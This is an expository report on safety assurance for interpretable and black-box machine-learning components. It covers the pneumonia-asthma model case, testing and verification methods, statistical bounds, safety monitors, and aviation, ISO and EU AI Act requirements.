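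The type of input may matter for the same reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that people can often check an image by eye but have less intuition about a table of numbers or a sensor trace. Operators may therefore depend most on an explanation when it is hardest to tell that it is wrong. Fog or noise could also make images hard to check, but the experiments with flats, houses, students and fetuses did not deliberately degrade any inputs.

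Warnings have had mixed results. In two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, telling people that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to follow its mistakes. In the third, people still followed incorrect suggestions while the AI was helping them, although the warning reduced their errors when they later worked alone. A general warning does not show an operator which output to doubt, unlike the red message about the odd flats.

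Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, and the third experiment with flats fits that finding. A radiologist could work this way, but a pilot could not when responding to a TCAS II advisory, because pilots are expected to react within 5 seconds.

A hospital cannot count on its doctors to discover a faulty model by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, though its experiments simplified treatment to a choice of whether to give a drug.

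### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of an engineer inspecting a model. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried an algorithm that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

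Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The fault came from a shift between the training data, in which these patients received intensive care, and the intended use, in which the model would help decide whether they received it. Better measurements would not have prevented the fault, because the inputs were correct.

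The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the network contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. The regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but an engineer could correct that by changing one weight.

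Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with terms for some pairs of inputs to records of 14,199 patients. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, so the readable model was no less accurate on this dataset. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating both new patterns before using the model.

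The curves also showed how the model handled missing values. A zero in the dataset meant that staff had not taken a measurement or had assumed it was normal. The model gave a low risk to patients with a zero for breathing rate or for blood urea, a test of kidney function, presumably because staff had measured these less often in patients who looked well. If a broken monitor or a lost blood sample also produced a zero, the model would treat the missing reading as a sign of low risk. An engineer who had seen the curves could add a separate code for failed measurements.

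Finding a fault is easier than repairing it. Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Deleting it would treat patients with asthma as average, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. Redrawing it would require a doctor to supply the new value, because the records do not show how untreated patients would have fared. After either change, related inputs such as wheezing might still reflect part of the old pattern.

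### Whether black-box testing could have found it

An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the asthma fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for asthma patients would have been right about most of them. Correcting the fault could have lowered the test score.

A different black-box test could have found the asthma error. An engineer could take each patient's record, switch asthma from "no" to "yes", change nothing else and compare the two predictions. Repeating this for all 46 inputs and 14,199 patients would take about 650,000 comparisons, which a computer can make quickly. The results would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor would still have to recognise that as absurd, as with a readable rule.

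The readable model's advantage is a complete list of things to check. Only the additive model's 46 single-input terms and ten pairs affect its output. A neural network with the same inputs could respond to any of 1,035 pairs or 15,180 groups of three, and an engineer who switched one input at a time might miss a fault that appears only with certain combinations of inputs. Some of the altered records would also be inconsistent. For example, switching asthma on would not change the input that counts the patient's diseases.

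The 1990s team found the fault by reading a different model, trained on the same kind of data, and inferring what the network they were considering had learned. An engineer who has to use a black box can do the same, but the readable model may not reveal all of the black box's faults. Caruana (2017) raised this concern in a talk, asking what other bad patterns the rule learner had failed to reveal. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk, but nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no such rules.

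Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also successfully inspected a model they had built. Seeing its large coefficient for bathrooms helped them predict the failure and design the three-bathroom flat, and they say that similar analysis would have been harder with a black box. However, the formula distracted the participants who had to notice the failure.

These cases show that engineers can find serious faults by reading a model, but not how often they do. Nobody counted the faults that remained in the pneumonia model, and the 2015 team already knew to look for asthma. In a controlled test, researchers would plant known faults in several models and compare how many faults engineers found by reading the models with how many they found by black-box testing in the same amount of time.

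Even a complete list of a model's terms can be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. At one minute per graph, an engineer could review the pneumonia model in about an hour, but this one would take roughly 74 hours. In the paper, they showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model. Such a list can explain a single prediction to a doctor, but it would miss a fault like the asthma rule, which lowers the predicted risk.

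## What safety assurance requires of each kind of component

Reading the pneumonia model exposed the asthma fault, but nobody could say how many other faults were left. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, therefore needs more than an engineer's reading of the model. It has to specify what the component should do, show by analysis and testing that the component does it, and explain how anyone would notice if it stopped.

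Aviation has some of the most detailed published guidance on safety assurance for conventional software and trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 to prepare for binding rules. For conventional aviation software, engineers use "development assurance", deriving the code from requirements and then showing that it meets them. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so EASA proposes "learning assurance", which also covers the data and the training process.

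### Written rules

With written rules, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical aircraft software, standards also call for tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a vehicle brakes when an object is near, getting closer and in its lane, four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different one false.

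Such tests can miss what happens when a reading is missing. Suppose the rule is "brake if the distance is below 20 m". Many programming languages represent a missing number by a special value, and any such comparison with that value is false, so the vehicle does not brake. The rule "continue only if the distance is at least 20 m" gives the same result for every valid reading but makes the vehicle brake when the reading is missing. A reviewer can find this difference in one line of code, provided someone has specified what the vehicle should do without a reading.

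Proof and tracing cannot show that the requirements describe the world adequately. The developers of ACAS X left parallel runway approaches out of their model, so checking the table against that model could not have revealed the omission. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence for every number and assumption in the rule, such as accident records for the smallest dangerous obstacle and measurements for the braking rate on wet roads.

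It also needs to show how often the validity conditions fail. Engineers can measure this much faster than they can measure crash rates. If a test fleet loses laser echoes 100 separate times in 10,000 hours, the rate is about one per 100 hours, give or take roughly 20%. The test vehicles must have driven in the places and seasons in which the system will be used. Someone also has to decide what a vehicle should do when a condition fails.

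In service, the operator has to keep counting these failures and watch for changes in the surroundings. The proof for Depth Clustering, the laser detector, holds only for obstacles at least 17 cm wide at 75 m. If a city installs thinner bollards, a vehicle could lose its guarantee even if its sensor and software haven't changed.

### An interpretable trained model

Proving a property of a small trained model can be as easy as proving one of a written rule. The earlier hospital tree raises an alert if the breathing rate is above 24, and otherwise raises one only if the systolic pressure is below 95. An inspector can prove that every patient with a pressure below 95 triggers an alert just by checking the tree's three leaves, because the one leaf without an alert contains only patients with a pressure of 95 or more.

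The proof extends easily to measurement error. If the breathing rate can be wrong by up to two breaths a minute, every patient whose true rate is above 26 still triggers an alert. For an additive model, the height of each curve gives a similar limit.

But an algorithm chose the thresholds from past patients' records, so the safety case also depends on those records. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions the model has to handle, and to show that the data cover it. Developers must also trace the data to their origin, check the labels and, for safety-related uses, keep every test example out of the training data.

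Tests can rarely cover every combination of conditions. With ten conditions, such as brightness and rainfall, each divided into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰ or almost 10 million combinations. EASA asks for performance results that cover all pairs of conditions, which means 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of ranges. A few dozen well-chosen combinations can include all these pairs, but they could still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as darkness, rain and glare.

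Data preparation can also introduce faults. One of EASA's options for missing values is to fill them in, generally with the dataset average. If the average breathing rate were 20, this would lower the risk estimate for the earlier example patient from 27% to 5%, as if a nurse had recorded the rate wrongly. An inspector who reads only the model's curves would miss this fault, because it occurs before the data reach the model.

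The developer then has to show that the model generalises, which means that its error on new cases will be close to its error in development. EASA gives a bound from statistical learning theory. With n training examples, the gap between the two errors is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

√((d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ))/n).

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11. The table uses δ = 0.05.

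| Model class | VC dimension | Training examples | Largest gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, ten inputs | 11 | 100,000 | 3.3 percentage points |
| Linear classifier, ten inputs | 11 | 1 million | 1.2 percentage points |
| Hypothetical neural network | 1 million | 10 million | 55 percentage points |

The network's figure is useless as a guarantee. The developer would need about 90 billion examples to reduce it to 1.2 points. EASA also concludes that bounds for large models are often too wide without an unreasonable amount of data.

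A separate test set removes most of this advantage of simple models. For a finished model and n fresh test cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), whatever the model's complexity. With 10,000 test cases, the limit is 1.2 points for both the linear classifier and the network. EASA accepts bounds of this kind in principle, but notes that they require a large test set in addition to the training data.

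Like the theorems on simple models, neither bound covers distribution shift, such as a move to a hospital with different patients. A doctor who reads the model can recognise that a curve would mislead in a new setting, but the developer still has to test for the shift.

### A black box

A black box needs the same evidence about data and generalisation, but more of the case has to come from testing because the developer can't read its logic. EASA distinguishes a trained model's stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from its robustness in adverse conditions. Robustness tests include fog and snow where these are part of the operational design domain, inputs from outside that domain, and "adversarial" inputs chosen to make the model fail.

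EASA also wants the component to detect inputs unlike those it was built for. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9% of its warnings are real. On a camera recording ten frames a second, the detector would give a false warning about every ten seconds.

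A higher threshold would reduce false warnings but let more unfamiliar inputs through. The 95% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because developers can test the detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or imagined.

Errors may be hard to see once a system is in service. A hospital learns within a day or so whether a patient deteriorated, but a vehicle that drives safely past an undetected pedestrian may leave no sign of the miss. Operators can watch for changes in the inputs, such as images darker than those used in training, but they also need people or another sensor to check a sample of recordings. EASA uses the term "model drift" for a gradual loss of fit between the model and its surroundings.

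### What formal verification of a network can prove

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a proof about every input in a stated region. A very small network shows how it works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂.

A positive y means "brake". The task is to prove that y is positive whenever x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.4.

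A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. The lowest value of h₁ is 0.1 and the highest value of h₂ is 0.3, so y is at least −0.2. This bound doesn't rule out "don't brake", which is what −0.2 would mean. But the lowest h₁ occurs only at x₁ = 0.5 and the highest h₂ only at x₁ = 0.9, so the two can't occur together.

An exact method treats the two states of h₂ as separate cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, y = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. This proves that the output is positive throughout the region.

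Each ReLU unit in a neural network can double the number of cases a verifier must check. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 of these units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The Reluplex algorithm made verifying these networks feasible by splitting a unit into two cases only when it had to.

The ACAS Xu networks also had inputs with physical meanings, so engineers could state properties in terms of distance and speed. For camera images, nobody can formally define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove something narrower, for example that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 1% of the brightness range cannot change the network's answer. Fog changes many pixels by far more than that, so such a proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't establish that the answer is right, and a network that mistakes a child for an object could still pass. EASA considers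 formal methods promising for robustness but limited, in current research, to local evaluations of this kind.

A proof also applies only to one exact version of the network. Developers often convert a trained network to a different number format or simplify it so that it can run on the vehicle's hardware. EASA therefore asks them to show that these changes preserve the model's properties.

### Perception contracts

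A perception contract, the approach in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, limits only what the perception module may output for each true state, so engineers don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels. They prove that the rest of the system is safe for every permitted output, then collect evidence that the module stays within the limits.

For example, suppose the contract requires the estimated distance to a stationary obstacle at distance d to lie between 0.95d − 0.5 and 1.05d + 0.5 metres. With the 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier safe-speed example, a vehicle at 20 m/s needs 43.3 m to stop. At ten estimates a second, the vehicle moves 2 m between estimates, so one must come when the obstacle is between 43.3 and 45.3 m away.

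At that moment, the estimate can be at most 1.05 × 45.3 + 0.5 = 48.1 m, so a rule that brakes at any estimate below 49 m will always stop the vehicle in time. The contract's lower limit also rules out very early braking, because an obstacle more than about 52 m away cannot produce an estimate below 49 m.

The proof holds for a neural network, a hand-written detector or any other module that satisfies the contract. A network that misses the obstacle violates the contract, so the proof doesn't cover that case. Engineers can allow for brief lapses with a larger margin. At a threshold of 53 m, the vehicle brakes too late only if three successive estimates all violate the contract. The larger margin helps much less if a patch of fog affects all three.

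The contract replaces an open question about images with a measurable one about distances. A developer still has to show how often the module violates the contract, and for a black-box module that evidence is mostly statistical.

### Bounds from tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

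(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Depth Clustering missed none of the 7,565 relevant obstacles in a test on Waymo recordings. If these were independent trials, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3/7,565, or about one obstacle in 2,500. That rate could still be far too high for a vehicle that passes thousands of obstacles a day.

Repeated scans of the same objects weaken this bound.

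| What counts as one independent trial | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each labelled obstacle in each scan | 7,565 | 0.04% |
| Each object, if it appeared in 50 scans on average | about 151 | 2% |
| Each recorded scene | 16 | 17% |

The 50 scans are an illustrative assumption. Counting scenes is the most cautious choice, and it gives a bound on the chance that a scene contains any miss. The right figure depends on how strongly failures cluster. If a detector fails because of a vehicle's unusual paint, hundreds of scans of that vehicle add little information.

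Repeated attempts can also make a test misleading. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 cases without a failure. If a developer tests five equally bad versions, each on fresh data, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. Adjusting a model after a failure and retesting it on the same data can also mislead, and EASA warns that the developer may then need a new, independent test set.

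To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in ten million hours, a developer needs 30 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take about three and a half years to accumulate those hours. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. After a software update, the developer might have to restart the count unless they can show that the update leaves the tested behaviour unchanged.

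The same arithmetic applies to written rules, which need fewer trials only to the extent that analysis has already answered part of the question. If a proof covers every case in which the validity conditions hold, testing can focus on how often those conditions hold, which takes thousands of hours instead of millions.

### A black box with an inspectable monitor

Adding a monitor appears to greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the network dangerously overlooks an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. To reach one unhandled miss in ten million hours, the monitor may fail in only one of every 10,000 such cases. Showing this by testing takes 30,000 such cases without a failure, which sounds much easier than testing for 30 million hours.

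However, each case must be a real miss by the network. At one miss per 1,000 hours, collecting 30,000 of them takes 30 million hours, so nothing is gained. Engineers can create misses artificially, as Bansal and colleagues did by deleting the obstacle from the network's output. But an artificial miss on a clear day is an easy test for a laser monitor, and real misses may be concentrated in fog and glare.

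An inspectable monitor is therefore useful mainly because engineers can analyze it. Suppose they have proved that it detects every relevant obstacle while its validity conditions hold, and these conditions fail during 1% of driving time. If the network's misses were spread evenly over time, 1% of them would go unhandled, or one every 100,000 hours.

Now suppose the network misses obstacles 20 times as often when the monitor's conditions fail. About 17% of all misses then happen at those times, and an unhandled miss occurs once in about 6,000 hours. If the vehicle recognised 99% of those periods and slowed enough to be safe, an unhandled miss would occur once in about 600,000 hours, still about 17 times too often.

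A safety case for the combination therefore has to cover the conditions in which both parts fail. It also has to specify which output takes priority, how quickly the monitor must act, and whether braking is always a safe response. If the monitor was itself trained from data, as Salvi's fuzzy rules were, it needs its own evidence about its training data and how well it generalises.

One advantage of the combination in service is that every disagreement between its two parts leaves a record engineers can study. When both parts miss the same object, they don't disagree, so someone also has to check recordings in which nothing seemed to happen.

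| | Written rules | Interpretable trained model | Black box | Black box with written monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Decision in terms of sensor readings; validity conditions; response to missing data | Task, operating conditions and data requirements | The same, plus limits on output error | Both parts, and when the monitor takes over |
| Analyse | Trace and prove the logic; justify each assumption | Read every term or leaf; check the data and their preparation | Check the data; prove local or contract properties where possible | Prove the monitor's logic; look for shared causes of failure |
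| Test | Sensor limits, unusual surroundings, needless activations | Fresh cases, shifted cases, missing values | The same, with more tests for odd combinations and unfamiliar inputs | Real and artificial misses in bad conditions |
| Watch in service | Failures of the validity conditions | Changes in inputs and outcomes | The same, plus samples checked by people or another sensor | Disagreements, needless interventions and samples without either |
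| Hardest to show | That the rules describe the world | That past data represent future use | That no untested combination is dangerous | That the two parts rarely fail together |

### What aviation rules accept

EASA's concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. It does not require an interpretable model. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed view of the model's inner workings, while a pilot needs information suited to the current situation. A developer might partly meet the definition with a post-hoc explanation, but reliability is hard to achieve because the explanation may not match what the model computes.

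The paper allows developers to choose a simpler model that fits the data less closely, as long as it still meets the performance targets, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. It doesn't require developers with a more accurate black box to switch to a simpler model.

EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to understand a learned model's inner workings well enough to meet every objective, and it treats the remaining gap as a risk to reduce by other means. For now, it restricts learned components to uses where a failure would be less serious. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses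 unlabelled data, only at level D or below.

This limit applies to any trained component, even one that people can read. It covers a three-leaf decision tree learned from data as well as a deep network. If an engineer wrote the same tree by hand and justified each threshold, it would be conventional software, which has no such limit.

Adding a monitor does not remove the restriction either. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to each of two independent items that support the same function. EASA does not currently allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component.

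The binding rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will address reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI later.

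A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by 10 September 2026 EASA had closed comments on the first proposal but had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system could be and would not let a model keep learning in operation. Developers would have to make updates offline through a controlled process. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators and keep records that let investigators trace what happened.

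The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This position would exclude many systems that EASA's approach could allow at lower levels of criticality.

Of the components covered in these plans, knowledge-based systems are the most similar to written rules. EASA (2026) added them, under the name symbolic AI, to Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary, the draft separates them from traditional programs in which people write every rule into the code. In a knowledge-based system, a reasoning engine draws inferences from stored facts and rules, so a reviewer who can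 read every rule may still not foresee every conclusion. If the summary is right, a simple braking rule would stay under existing software standards.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. This lets a developer offer a proof, a test campaign or a readable model, but makes it harder to know in advance what evidence will be enough.

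According to EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if the approved organisation using it fully and independently verifies its outputs. Certified Control also rests on the idea that independent checking can replace evidence about the model, but EASA's statement covers tools used by organisations, not systems that control an aircraft in flight.

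### Standards for machines, road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can assess with existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them. Class III covers technology that has no known set of such properties and methods.

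A small decision tree on measured variables could plausibly belong in Class I, while a neural network that processes camera images is more likely to belong in Class II or III. Readability makes it easier to argue for Class I, but the class depends on which assurance methods are available. The document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC started work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to provide them.

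For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the functional-safety standard that Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined. The older standard assumes complete specifications, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the data and the model's development, testing and behaviour in operation. It does not limit developers to interpretable models, so a car maker can argue that a black-box model is safe if the evidence is good enough.

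Under ISO 14971, medical device manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after sale. ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 gives guidance on applying that process to machine learning. In the pneumonia example, the hazard would be that a high-risk patient is sent home because of the model's prediction. The manufacturer could find the cause from a readable curve or a black-box test, and the process allows either.

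### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, with instructions that describe their accuracy and limitations. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a monitor could be part of the evidence that a system is robust.

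Neither article requires a model that people can read. A supplier could try to satisfy Article 13 with clear instructions, measured error rates and explanations of individual outputs. Whether that is enough for a particular black box depends on its use and on how authorities interpret "sufficiently transparent".

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), they are postponed until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that EU sectoral law already covers. The amendments also make an exception for machinery.

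Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as the response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Aircraft makers will therefore meet duties on transparency and robustness mainly through aviation rules.

Many hand-written systems fall outside the Act. Under its recitals, which explain how to read the law, the definition of AI should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. The corridor rule for braking would probably be exempt, but a three-leaf tree learned from data could be covered. An exempt braking system must still meet the vehicle's safety rules, which may require evidence that its assumptions about the road are true.
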